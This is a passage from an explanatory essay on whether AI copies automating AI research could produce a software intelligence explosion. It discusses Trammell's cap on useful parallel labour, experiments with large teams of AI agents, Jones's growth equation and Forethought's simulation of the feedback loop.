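| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | Blow-up, no delay |
| 0.85 | 7.1 times | 355 times | Blow-up, but later |
| 0.72 | 5.3 times | 146 times | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | Percentage growth falls |

In the third row, the laboratory can use 53 percent of its copies after a tenfold gain in efficiency and 15 percent after a thousandfold gain. By then it has 146 times as much useful labour as at the start, but its growth no longer accelerates. A constant share of idle copies slows growth much less. If half the copies were always idle and λ were 0.5, the blow-up would take about 41 percent longer to arrive.

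The threshold depends on r. At r = 1.1, usable labour would have to grow almost as fast as the number of copies (φ above 0.91) for the acceleration to continue, while at r = 3 it could grow much more slowly. At r = 1 or less, growth would not blow up even without the cap.

This changes what we can infer from historical evidence. In the standard model, full automation leads to an explosion if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort spent on them. Trammell's model also rules out an explosion on fixed inputs if quality has grown more slowly than effort. But faster growth doesn't guarantee an explosion in his model, because the outcome also depends on the returns to investment in parallelization technology, which hardly anyone has studied. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the report under a headline that the constraints could "delay, or even prevent" a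 singularity. Trammell himself expects automated research to produce a technological explosion anyway, and he presents the cap as one of the quantities that determine whether and when software is part of it.

### Could copies avoid the cap?

Trammell grants that copies are far easier to organise than people. A new copy has the same weights as the others, and an engineer can also give it the same context, meaning the text of the task so far. It needs no weeks of settling in, and it can read every colleague's code and experiment logs. Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together usefully. But a population of copies that keeps growing would eventually reach the new limit too.

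Sharing everything would also use many tokens. If each of the laboratory's 100,000 copies wrote a 500-token summary every day, together they would produce 50 million tokens a day. Based on the software tasks that METR measured, a copy uses 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do a day's human work, so a copy that read every summary would use more tokens on reading than on research. Reading a token takes less compute than writing one, but the copies would still face the coordination problem of deciding who reads what.

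Developers are working on coordination between agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes systems in which engineers assign each agent a fixed role in advance. It predicts that models will instead learn in training to start copies when they need them and to coordinate the work themselves. Without good coordination, parallel work can be expensive even on a small scale. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories reached their results sooner than one did, but they cost about three times as much and duplicated some work.

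Likeness between copies causes a different problem, because copies that think alike also make the same mistakes. Suppose a laboratory asks n copies how promising an experiment is and averages their answers. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging leaves

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

of the error variance of a single answer. This has the same form as the time formula behind Amdahl's law, with shared error in place of sequential work. At ρ = 0.1, a million copies judge no better than ten independent researchers would. At ρ = 1, they judge no better than one.

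A coordinator can stop identical copies from all testing the same idea by giving each a different one, but it cannot assign an idea that none of them would think of. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and he considers the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation. He does not expect it to last, because developers can alter an artificial network much more freely than a brain. Training copies further on different material, or letting them keep learning from different experiences, could eventually make a group of AIs more varied than a human team of the same size.

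Variety would also have drawbacks. Each variant needs additional training, and copies with different weights lose some of the efficiency that chips gain by reading one set of weights for a whole group. Copies that have learned different things also have to explain more to each other, which makes them harder to coordinate than identical copies. Nobody knows how much variety would be worth these drawbacks.

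Improving the quality of researchers is probably the more promising way round the cap, which limits how many can work at once but need not limit how good each one is. A copy with better judgement about which experiments to run could make more progress from the same number of experiments, even if the laboratory had no use for another copy. Trammell lists this among the other ways automation could speed up research. The cap also creates a problem for Davidson's method of counting gains in quality as extra copies, because better researchers and more researchers are no longer interchangeable.

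The last reply is that the copies can raise the cap through research. In parallel computing, for example, programmers had tried for decades to divide up a common algorithm for the max-flow problem, which is to find how much can pass through a network at once. According to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, their best version ran only eight times as fast on 256 processors. A system called Fractal, from researchers at MIT and elsewhere, made it 322 times as fast. That exceeds the number of processors, so some of the gain must have come from something besides dividing the work.

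Fractal relies on speculative execution, in which processors start tasks before it is clear whether earlier tasks will affect them, then redo any that were affected. Copies of an AI system could do something similar in research. While an experiment runs, some could prepare the next step for one possible result and others for another, so the right preparation is ready when the result comes in. Much of that work would be wasted, and the experiment itself would take as long as before.

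Trammell answers that raising the cap is itself a research problem, with its own sequential steps and its own limit on useful labour. The max-flow case fits both views, because the cap rose a great deal, but only after decades of hardly moving. An explosion would require the cap to keep rising as the number of copies grew, and one large improvement is not enough to tell how fast it would rise.

Experiments could measure that rate. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of the small language model NanoGPT more efficient. Researchers would record the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then test how much that size changes with better coordination tools. Each group should have the same fixed period, because the easy improvements run out in a long project and researchers could mistake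 the resulting slowdown for duplication.

His full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also proposes studying the history of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train the model as quickly as possible. A large enough group could have found all the winning improvements at the same time if they work independently, but even a very large group would probably have had to find them one after another if most of them help only once earlier ones are in place.

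## What experiments with many agents have found

Since late 2025, researchers have given one task to groups of up to 1,024 AI agents and compared them with smaller groups or single agents. Some groups did several times as well as one agent, and others did much worse. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers organised the work. The agents can each attempt the whole task alone, with a checker picking the best attempt; they can divide the task or share results as they go; or they can discuss a question and settle on one answer, often by a vote.

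The comparisons also differ in what they hold constant. Ten agents working for six hours use about ten times as much computing as one agent working for the same time, so part of any gain may come from the extra computing. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips needs to know what a larger group achieves with the same total computing.

### Independent attempts with a checker

Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem, and a program can check whether a solution is correct. The chance that at least one of N independent agents solves it is

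1 − (1 − 0.05)^N

which comes to 40 percent for ten agents and 99.4 percent for a hundred. If each agent's chance is only 0.01 percent, a hundred agents together have a 1 percent chance. Repeated attempts therefore help most with problems that a model can already solve now and then.

Many research tasks have a score to improve, such as the speed of a piece of code, rather than a single right answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested 12 such tasks, ranging from speeding up code for AI chips to writing formal proofs. On each task, they ran about 100 independent agents for 12 hours each, all using Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. The best of 50 agents achieved 81 to 100 percent of the improvement achieved by the best of 100.

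A simple model explains the slowdown. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. An exact calculation puts the best of 10 attempts 1.5σ above the mean on average, the best of 100 at 2.5σ and the best of 1,000 at 3.2σ. The gain never quite stops, but each tenfold increase in agents adds less than the one before.

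The invented laboratory would gain little if it used its copies only to make repeated attempts at the same problem. Going from 1,000 attempts to 100,000 raises the best attempt's margin over the average from 3.2 to 4.4 standard deviations. If progress in each round of research is proportional to that margin, each round makes only about 35 percent more progress. With λ = 0.5, the same hundredfold increase would make research ten times as fast. The 35 percent figure is pessimistic, because a real laboratory would spread its copies over many problems before it let 100,000 of them repeat the same one.

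These results depend on the checker. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes tests of groups of independent agents whose answers a program joined without checking them. These groups succeeded on 37.0 percent of tasks, compared with 46.6 percent for a single agent with the same total token budget.

### Dividing the work

In the same study, Kim and colleagues found that a group's performance relative to a single agent's depends heavily on whether the task splits into parts. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and organisation, giving groups and single agents equal token budgets. On financial analysis, a group with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. One member could study company filings while another read regulatory news and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings.

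On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of group did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. To craft a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. Messages between the agents used up tokens that the single agent could spend on thinking.

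Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of group, the difference was −0.3 percent, because the large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The most robust pattern was that groups tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of a task set, since little was left to gain. The study tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with small budgets that averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. Newer agents with room for millions of tokens might use a smaller share of them on messages.

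Much larger groups can help when a task has thousands of parts. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents finished programs that they could run but not read, and asked them to write new programs that behaved the same way. The groups had no manager. Each agent announced which part it would take, wrote and tested the code, added it to the shared version and then chose another part. On five very large programs, one agent's versions passed an average of 19.3 percent of the tests after six hours. Eight agents reached 20.7 percent, 32 reached 26.5 percent and 128 reached 28.8 percent.

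On one of the five, a document converter called pandoc, the researchers used up to 1,024 agents. The score rose from 33.9 percent with one agent to 50.9 percent with 128 and 55.1 percent with 1,024. The runs had the same amount of time but not the same amount of computing, so the gain of about 4 percentage points from 128 to 1,024 agents required up to eight times as many tokens. A laboratory short of chips might do better to run several projects with 128 agents each.

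The pandoc runs also give a rough estimate of λ, the duplication exponent. The group of 128 had passed 30 percent of the tests at the 30-minute check, while the group of eight first reached that level at the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.4. However, the checks were far apart, and the researchers started only one agent every 30 seconds, so fewer than half of the 128 were running after 30 minutes. A program that agents can copy is also easier to divide than a research question, because the original shows what each part should do.

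Finding security flaws is another task that divides easily. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a group of 45 agents that searched 15 open-source software projects, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million, so the group found three times as many per token. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Within the core code, both approaches used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

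### Sharing results along the way

Agents can also work on the same problem and tell each other what they find, without dividing it up beforehand. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) compared teams of identical agents that shared a log against the same number of agents working alone. One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve these games easily.

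Teams of five agents solved 8.0 percent of the games, while the best of five independent agents solved 2.2 percent. It took 33 independent agents to match a team, and together they used 4.9 times as many tokens. On one game, all 64 agents that played alone failed, but teams of five solved it in 65 percent of trials. The gains in games solved came from only four of the 25 games, and most of the others were too hard for the model with or without a team.

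The researchers' logs show how sharing helped on another task, packing irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was too slow to benefit. A second agent read the suggestion, wrote a faster program and took the lead. A third improved the scoring rule by also counting contact with the walls. No agent working alone did as well, although some tried the same idea.

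| Task | Best independent result | Best result with communication | What was equal | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing pieces (higher is better) | 0.883 from 60 agents | 0.945 from 20 teams of three | Total agent-hours | Park and colleagues |
| Shrinking a program that reads handwritten digits (smaller is better) | 3,160 bytes from four agents | 1,957 bytes from a team of four | Number of agents and hours | Park and colleagues |
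| Formalising a mathematical proof (out of 100) | 19.0 from 100 agents | 54.8 from ten teams of ten | Total agent-hours | Wang and colleagues |

Communication initially slows progress. In the digit task, the team trailed the independent agents for about the first hour. In two of the puzzle games, Park and colleagues gave each team member a fifth of the usual moves, so that the team's total matched that of one ordinary agent. The team did worse than that agent. Teams also need a way to tell whether a teammate's result is an improvement. On a set of computer tasks without reliable feedback along the way, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones.

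Wang and colleagues' bell-curve model predicts when agents do better in teams than the same number working independently. On one of their tasks, a single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the model predicts that the best of 100 agents would score about 82. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams would score about 92. The teams gain less from repeated attempts, but their higher average more than makes up for it. Across all 12 tasks, ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents by 27 percent on average, though they did worse on two tasks.

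### When a team gets too large

Wang and colleagues found that ten separate teams of ten agents beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks they tried, by 8 to 30 percent. The single team's score dropped on every task as the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Agents often copy whichever solution is ahead, which spreads good ideas quickly but leaves fewer agents exploring others. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

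Part of the fall may come from the forum, whose index listed only new and unread posts for the teams of 64 and 100. A better forum might have supported a larger team, and Trammell calls this kind of improvement parallelization technology. The researchers also ran each large team size at most five times.

Other experiments found lower limits. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested teams of agents on scientific problems. The largest team was never the best, and on one task the two smallest teams both beat the standard team of nine. The researchers recommend using no more agents than the computing available for experiments can keep busy. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use instead of quality in building applications. Tokens used per agent were lowest at about eight agents and then rose as coordination took up more of the work.

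These limits differ from the pandoc result because the tasks differ. A large program such as pandoc has thousands of behaviours that agents can reproduce separately, and nearly every one counts towards the score. Most of Wang and colleagues' tasks reward one best solution, so a hundred agents that share everything may all refine the same design.

Shared notes do not reliably prevent duplication either. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared notes while improving a software library. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features. They chose the first before either could see the other's attempt. One agent then posted a claim to the second, but the other built it anyway. Posting a claim prevents duplication only if the other agents read it in time.

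Assigning roles might prevent such overlaps, but the evidence is mixed. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of handing out tasks, the teams did worse than independent agents on all three tasks with reported results, because the workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) instead combined shared experience with specialised roles and guidance from a leader. On speeding up code for AI chips and related tasks, these agents produced code that ran in 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than code from independent agents. The improvement over sharing without roles was as large as 33.9 percent, so in at least one case sharing alone must have produced slower code than not sharing.

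Results on AI research itself are scarcer. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four parallel agents on four tasks. The extra agents helped on three tasks, by 21 percent on one of them, but did not help on the fourth, which was research into training a small language model. Progress also slowed with time. On the task with the 21 percent gain, the parallel agents improved by only 1.2 percent over the second half of their budget.

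### Voting and copies that think alike

Without a checker, a group of copies can choose an answer by voting. Suppose each copy answers 60 percent of questions correctly. If the copies' mistakes were independent, a majority of 101 copies would be right about 98 percent of the time. But if every copy makes the same mistake on 30 percent of the questions, a vote can be right on at most 70 percent, however many copies take part.

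Debate between agents gave little overall benefit in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Groups that debated before choosing an answer succeeded on 47.7 percent of tasks, against 46.6 percent for a single agent, and took about 26 turns instead of seven. The effect again varied widely by task. Debate raised scores on financial analysis by 74.5 percent and lowered them on the Minecraft task by 41.5 percent.

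In Anthropic's experiments, groups of AI agents often failed to use their members' combined knowledge when they discussed a decision. Each group of four had to make a choice, such as whom to hire. All four agents knew facts that favoured the wrong choice, while the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of cases, though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Agents in these groups often failed to mention what only they knew, or gave way once the rest agreed. Groups of the newer Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of cases.

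Copies also tend to have the same ideas. When 30 copies of one model started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, and more than half chose either a program that renders realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. The copies in this group could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

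Kim and colleagues measured how similar the content of agents' outputs was, on a scale where 1 means the same. Groups averaged between 0.41 and 0.50, and very similar outputs were associated with slightly lower success (a correlation of −0.14). These figures don't measure ρ, the correlation between copies' errors, because copies can also agree when they are right. Mixing different models did not solve the problem in a small trial of 13 groups. Mixed groups with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than groups of only the stronger model, while mixed groups that used debate scored 2 points higher.

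In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that more computing and more agents will bring more loss and repetition. He argues that similar models draw on the same range of solutions, so a laboratory could not usefully direct 10,000 of them at one problem. He also expects the number of agents to be limited by people's ability to manage them, since a researcher may find useful work for three or four agents a day but few could for 300. The experiments with independent attempts and large teams support his point about repetition. But the agents that rebuilt pandoc found their own work, and the group still gained from growing beyond 128 agents, so a shortage of human managers need not limit every kind of project.

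### What agent teams have built

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a larger project, in which 16 agents working in parallel wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked on shared code without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

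Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler software, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that he was generally impressed, but concluded that software design and long-term maintenance become more important as AI takes over writing code. Engineers had built many C compilers before, so the agents had a clear goal and known designs to follow. The project did not include a comparison with a smaller team, so it does not show how many agents were useful.

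*Athanor* (2026) reports a project closer to the work of an AI laboratory. Four agents took a raw language model with 4 billion weights and carried out its post-training, the further training that turns such a model into a useful assistant. After 104 hours and about $12,000 for chips and agents, their version scored 48.2 on tests held back until the end, compared with 47.9 for the developer's released version. The agents mostly recombined known methods and settled on one recipe early. They often checked the form of their training data but rarely checked whether it was correct.

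The number of changes that agents propose can overstate how much they get done. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. In the groups of 80, agents based on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few became part of the game. The agents abandoned many that conflicted with each other. Newer models got most of their changes accepted, though some did so mainly by avoiding each other's files. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and the wrong speed for human players.

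### Beyond the scale of these experiments

The largest group in these experiments had 1,024 agents running for six hours, so it did at most about 6,000 agent-hours of work. If one agent counts as one researcher-equivalent, the invented laboratory would do that much work in under four minutes. The post-training project ran for 104 hours, but with only four agents. None of the experiments had thousands of agents do open-ended research for months, which would require them to choose the questions and keep going after the easy improvements ran out.

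Trammell's proposed experiment would fill part of this gap by giving increasingly large groups a fixed period to work on training NanoGPT. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) already provides some of what the experiment needs, since it turned 19 successive records from the NanoGPT contest into tasks for AI agents. Its 6,840 runs compared models, search methods and hints, but not groups of different sizes. Wang and colleagues varied group size over a fixed 12 hours, but on other tasks.

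How fast the useful group size rises as models and tools improve is the hardest thing to measure. Anthropic's game experiment gives an early sign that newer models can work in larger groups. Of the five models it tested, only the most recent, Claude Sonnet 5, got most of its changes accepted while its agents worked closely on the same files. But the comparison covers only a few closely spaced model generations and at most 80 agents, so it cannot show whether the useful group size would keep up if the number of copies doubled whenever software efficiency did.

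## When the copies' research multiplies the copies

Every improvement in the laboratory's software has two effects on the next one. It lets the same chips run more copies, which speeds research up, and it uses up one of the easier discoveries, which slows research down. Many forecasters weigh these effects with an equation from the economist Charles Jones. It is the earlier equation for the growth rate of A, with both sides multiplied by A:

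dA/dt = δ S^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant and, as before, S is research labour, λ is the duplication exponent and β is the difficulty exponent. If β is 0, a fixed research staff raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same amount to A every year, so the percentage increase falls.

### If the number of copies stays fixed

Suppose the invented laboratory keeps exactly 100,000 researcher-equivalents at work and gives every gain in software efficiency to its customers. S is then a constant. Dividing both sides of the equation by A^(1−β) leaves only constants on the right. The left side becomes A^(β−1) dA/dt, which is the rate at which A^β rises, divided by β. So A^β grows in a straight line. If A starts at 1 and its growth rate on the day of automation is g, then after t years

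A^β = 1 + βgt

If the copies' work adds up, capability grows at a steady rate, and each addition is a smaller percentage gain than the last. Doubling the number of copies would make capability grow faster, but the rate would still be constant.

### Closing the loop

Now suppose the laboratory uses every gain to run more research copies. With the chips fixed, S rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

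growth rate of A = g × A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the extra copies multiply the speed of research by 2^λ and the extra difficulty divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r, the returns to software research (λ/β), is above 1. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the extra copies still help, but not enough to offset the extra difficulty. Epoch AI also puts the dividing line at r = 1, with "potentially hyperbolic" growth above it and gradual slowing below.

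The equation is a case of dA/dt = kA^p, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. If r is above 1, the blow-up therefore comes after

1 / ((λ − β) × g) years

The value of r determines whether a blow-up happens, but the date also depends on λ, which affects both the jump in speed on the first day and the acceleration afterwards. At r = 1.2, the laboratory's hundredfold rise in research labour leads to a blow-up after 26 months if λ is 0.4, 13 months if it is 0.5 and less than 3 months if it is 0.75. If λ is 0.5 but r is only 1.05, the blow-up comes after almost four years.

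### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

An older toy model, which a theorist posted on an online forum, seems to show that diminishing returns slow growth. In the model, intelligence is a function of all the research done so far, and the speed of research equals intelligence. If intelligence rises in proportion to total research, it grows exponentially. If it rises with the cube root of total research, it eventually grows only like the square root of time. If it rises with the logarithm, it is still below 17 after a million steps. Exponential growth is the fastest outcome the post considers, and it requires returns that do not diminish.

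The model assumes that, without diminishing returns, each unit of research raises intelligence by a fixed amount. Someone replying below the post objected that a clever software trick more often improves efficiency by a percentage, say 10 percent. If every unit of research adds 10 percent, intelligence in the model becomes infinite after about ten and a half units of time. The theorist agreed that percentage gains made strong feedback more plausible, and called this a simple point he had not thought about.

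In Jones's terms, the toy model sets λ at 1 and makes r equal to the power to which total research is raised: 1 for the straight line, 1/2 for the square root and 1/3 for the cube root. None of its cases has r above 1, so none could produce a blow-up. If percentage gains never got harder to find, β would be 0 and r would be infinite. In real software research, improvements do get harder to find, so r is finite, but it can still be above 1. The toy model therefore cannot settle the question without data on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

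### The laboratory's first year

The invented laboratory's old pace, a tripling every year, is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. Research now goes ten times as fast, so g is 10 × ln 3, or about 11. The table shows the factor by which A has grown since the day of automation. β is 0.625 in both the column with fixed copies and the column with r = 0.8.

| Months | Copies fixed | Loop closed, r = 0.8 | Loop closed, r = 1 | Loop closed, r = 1.2 |
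|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 | 11 | 16 | 23 |
| 6 | 11 | 65 | 240 | 1,500 |
| 9 | 18 | 290 | 3,800 | 1.1 million |
| 12 | 27 | 1,000 | 59,000 | 8 trillion |

If the number of copies stays fixed, a year of research makes the software 27 times as efficient, which would have taken three years at the old pace of tripling every year. But most of the speedup is gone by the end of the year, when efficiency is growing only about 1.3 times as fast as before automation.

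If r = 0.8 and the copies' research increases the number of copies, the year's gain is a thousandfold, equal to 6.3 years of progress at the former pace. By the end of the year, the chips can run a thousand times as many copies, which by itself would make research about 32 times as fast. But the remaining improvements have become about 75 times as hard to find, so research has slowed to 42 percent of its first-day speed, which is still more than four times the former pace. The feedback is too weak to accelerate growth, but it makes the year's gain 37 times as large as it would be with a fixed number of copies.

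At r = 1.2 (β = 0.417), the laboratory passes a 1,500-fold gain in six months, when research is 18 times as fast as before automation. The first doubling takes about 22 days, and each later one takes 5.6 percent less time than the last. All the doubling times add up to 399 days, so the equation gives an infinite gain after 13 months. The 8-trillion-fold gain at twelve months is already absurd, since it would let the same chips do the work of about 90 million researchers for every person alive.

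As with the simpler growth curves, the columns differ little at first. After one month, efficiency has risen 2.4-fold at r = 0.8 and 2.6-fold at r = 1.2. Even after three months, the gap is only about a factor of two, which a modest error in the estimated starting speed-up could hide.

Using the former pace as the standard of comparison also assumes faster progress than a fixed human staff could sustain, because improvements get harder for people too. At β = 0.625, a fixed staff of 1,000 humans would manage only a 2.3-fold gain over the same year. To keep tripling efficiency by hiring alone, the laboratory would have had to roughly quadruple its staff every year.

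### A large burst below the threshold

The burst at r = 0.8 fades because the laboratory's chips are fixed. If the number of chips keeps growing, feedback below the threshold can raise the growth rate for as long as the chips keep coming. Suppose chips grow by 10 percent a year. In the long run, software efficiency grows r times as fast as research labour, so at r = 0.8 the new chips lead to 8 percent growth in efficiency. That gain runs 8 percent more copies, whose work adds another 6.4 percent to growth in efficiency, and so on in ever smaller steps. Adding up the whole series, efficiency grows by 40 percent a year, five times as fast as it would without feedback. In general, the loop multiplies growth by

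1 / (1 − r)

which is 2 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9.

In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson builds a forecasting tool on this formula and credits the underlying point to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The tool also accounts for a second gain from automation, because the number and quality of automated researchers would rise with computing power, which has been growing faster than laboratories can hire people. With his quick guesses as inputs, software progress would be 3.3 times as fast. He takes software to be half of AI progress and growth in computing power to be the other half, so the calculation involves no explosion and makes overall progress 2.1 times as fast.

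*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) predicts that progress will jump once with each new generation of AI models and then return to something like its former pace, whereas most standard models of AI-assisted research predict a lasting acceleration. Each generation can find certain improvements without help, like a picker who can reach apples up to a certain height. Its agents quickly find those improvements and then run into steeply diminishing returns. Once another dollar spent on agents achieves no more than a dollar spent on people, the laboratory goes back to paying for human work as well.

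The two accounts fit different stages of automation. The apple-picking model describes agents that can do some of the research while people do the rest, which is roughly the position of AI laboratories today. The copies in the invented laboratory can do all of it, including the harder work that the apple-picking model leaves to people. Even so, the apple-picking model gives a reason for caution when estimating r from the months after a new AI model comes out, because a short burst of easy gains could look like the start of an acceleration.

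### A simulation with uncertain inputs

The invented laboratory uses one value for each input, but nobody knows the real values. Davidson and Houlden therefore simulated the loop with a range of values for each input in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their scenario begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times the labour. It assumes that computing power stays fixed from then on, and that people never pause the work to check its safety or catch up with what the AIs have done.

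The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. Before automation, software doubles every three months, a faster starting pace than the invented laboratory's. This counts improvements in the AIs' abilities as if they were extra copies. Automation divides the doubling time by the starting speed-up, and each later doubling takes 2^(β−αλ) times as long as the one before it, where α is the weight of labour, as opposed to computing for experiments, in producing research. Setting α = 1 gives the laboratory's equation. The returns also shrink by the same amount with every doubling, reaching zero at a ceiling where software can improve no further.

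The weight α matters because computing power for experiments does not grow in this scenario. In the median case λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, so r is 2.4. But α is 0.5, so doubling the number of copies multiplies the speed of research by 2^0.3, a gain of 23 percent, instead of by 2^0.6. Successive doublings get faster only if αr exceeds 1. Here it is 1.2, so the second doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the first.

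| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns, after the discount for fixed experiment computing | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Exponent on extra copies, after the same discount | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Forethought used several rough methods to estimate the starting speed-up. Five AI researchers, asked directly how much faster AI progress would go, gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. That mean corresponds to about 10 times for software alone, if software used to contribute half of AI progress and all of the extra progress comes from software. When asked about each source of speed-up separately, the same researchers gave higher figures, which combined to 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15, mostly from the AIs' speed.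 In the model, thirty times as many copies made research 2.8 times as fast, while thirty times the thinking speed made it 5.5 times as fast, because the discount for parallel work doesn't apply to faster thinking. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AIs would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

They then drew random combinations of the four inputs and ran the simulation for each. In 57 percent of runs, AI made at least three years of progress at the recent pace within one year, and in 18 percent it made at least ten. They round these figures to about 60 and 20 percent and advise readers not to trust more than the first digit. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. These years count progress from computing as well as software, so six years of software progress at the recent pace count as three years of AI progress.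 The invented laboratory at r = 0.8, with 6.3 years of software progress in its first year, would just pass the three-year threshold.

Much of the three-year result comes from the assumed starting speed-up. If software progress stayed six times as fast as before for a year, it would produce three years of overall progress, and about 60 percent of the starting speed-ups drawn from Forethought's range are at least that high. Acceleration matters more for the extreme outcomes. Software would have to improve 60 times as fast as before to produce ten years of progress within four months. That is nearly twice the highest starting speed-up in the range, but 12 percent of the runs still produce that much progress in that time.

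Under the same rule, progress can still come in a burst when returns are too low for acceleration. With discounted returns of 0.7, the median exponent and no ceiling, a starting speed-up of 8 gives about 1.9 years of overall progress in the first year, and a speed-up of 32 gives about 3.5. One forecaster lowered the starting speed-up to allow for easy improvements that earlier AIs would already have found, and still got about 2.5 years of progress in the first year.

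In the median run, acceleration is brief. The returns start at 1.2 and fall evenly to zero at the ceiling, so they drop below 1 a sixth of the way there. Software keeps improving quickly after that, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought concludes that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. This puts Forethought between Erdil and Barnett, whom it cites as doubting that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, and Bostrom, who found a transition to superintelligence within days or weeks plausible.

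In reality the automation would probably arrive in stages. A variant of the simulation raises the speed-up gradually over five years and starts from today's weaker AI, which is further from the ceiling and has median returns of 1.7. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changes, at 59 percent, but the chance of ten years' progress rises to 32 percent. This increase probably comes from the more favourable starting returns and the greater room for improvement rather than from gradual automation itself.

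### How much the guesses matter

One critic complained that the paper's equations and simulation give a false impression of how much anyone knows, and feared that casual readers would assume strong evidence lay behind them. For instance, the paper's estimate of the ceiling includes a gain of 3 to 30 times from fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning, but the critic found nothing in the paper to rule out 300 times, or 3 million. The estimate of the starting speed-up is based partly on guesses by five laboratory employees.

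One of the authors replied that the model is four lines of code and that most of the paper estimates the inputs in several ways. Writing the assumptions as equations lets other people see what follows from them and put in their own numbers. He granted that the figure for fundamental improvements was especially poorly grounded, and he removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as a forecast of how big the explosion would be. But he maintained that the paper contains evidence about size. Ten years of progress would make software about ten billion times as efficient, a far larger gain than AI researchers have ever achieved through better algorithms, and the returns could easily fall below 1 along the way.

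Another reader pointed out that much recent progress came from training larger models on existing text, such as books and the internet, and that adding researchers, however many, would not turn up another supply that large. The author agreed that not accounting for where new training data would come from was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. If the copies have to spend much of their computing power on generating good data, each improvement will take more computing power than past experience suggests.

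These objections affect some results more than others. An error in the ceiling matters little for the three-year figure, because the ceiling is at least six years of progress in every run. That figure depends far more on the starting speed-up, and the evidence for the speed-up is a handful of opinions and simple models. The ceiling is crucial for the ten-year figure, because the assumed range puts it below ten years in 40 percent of runs, which rules out ten years of progress in those runs whatever the returns. The author conceded that his uncertainty about the ceiling should have been much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more probable.

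## Estimating the returns to software research

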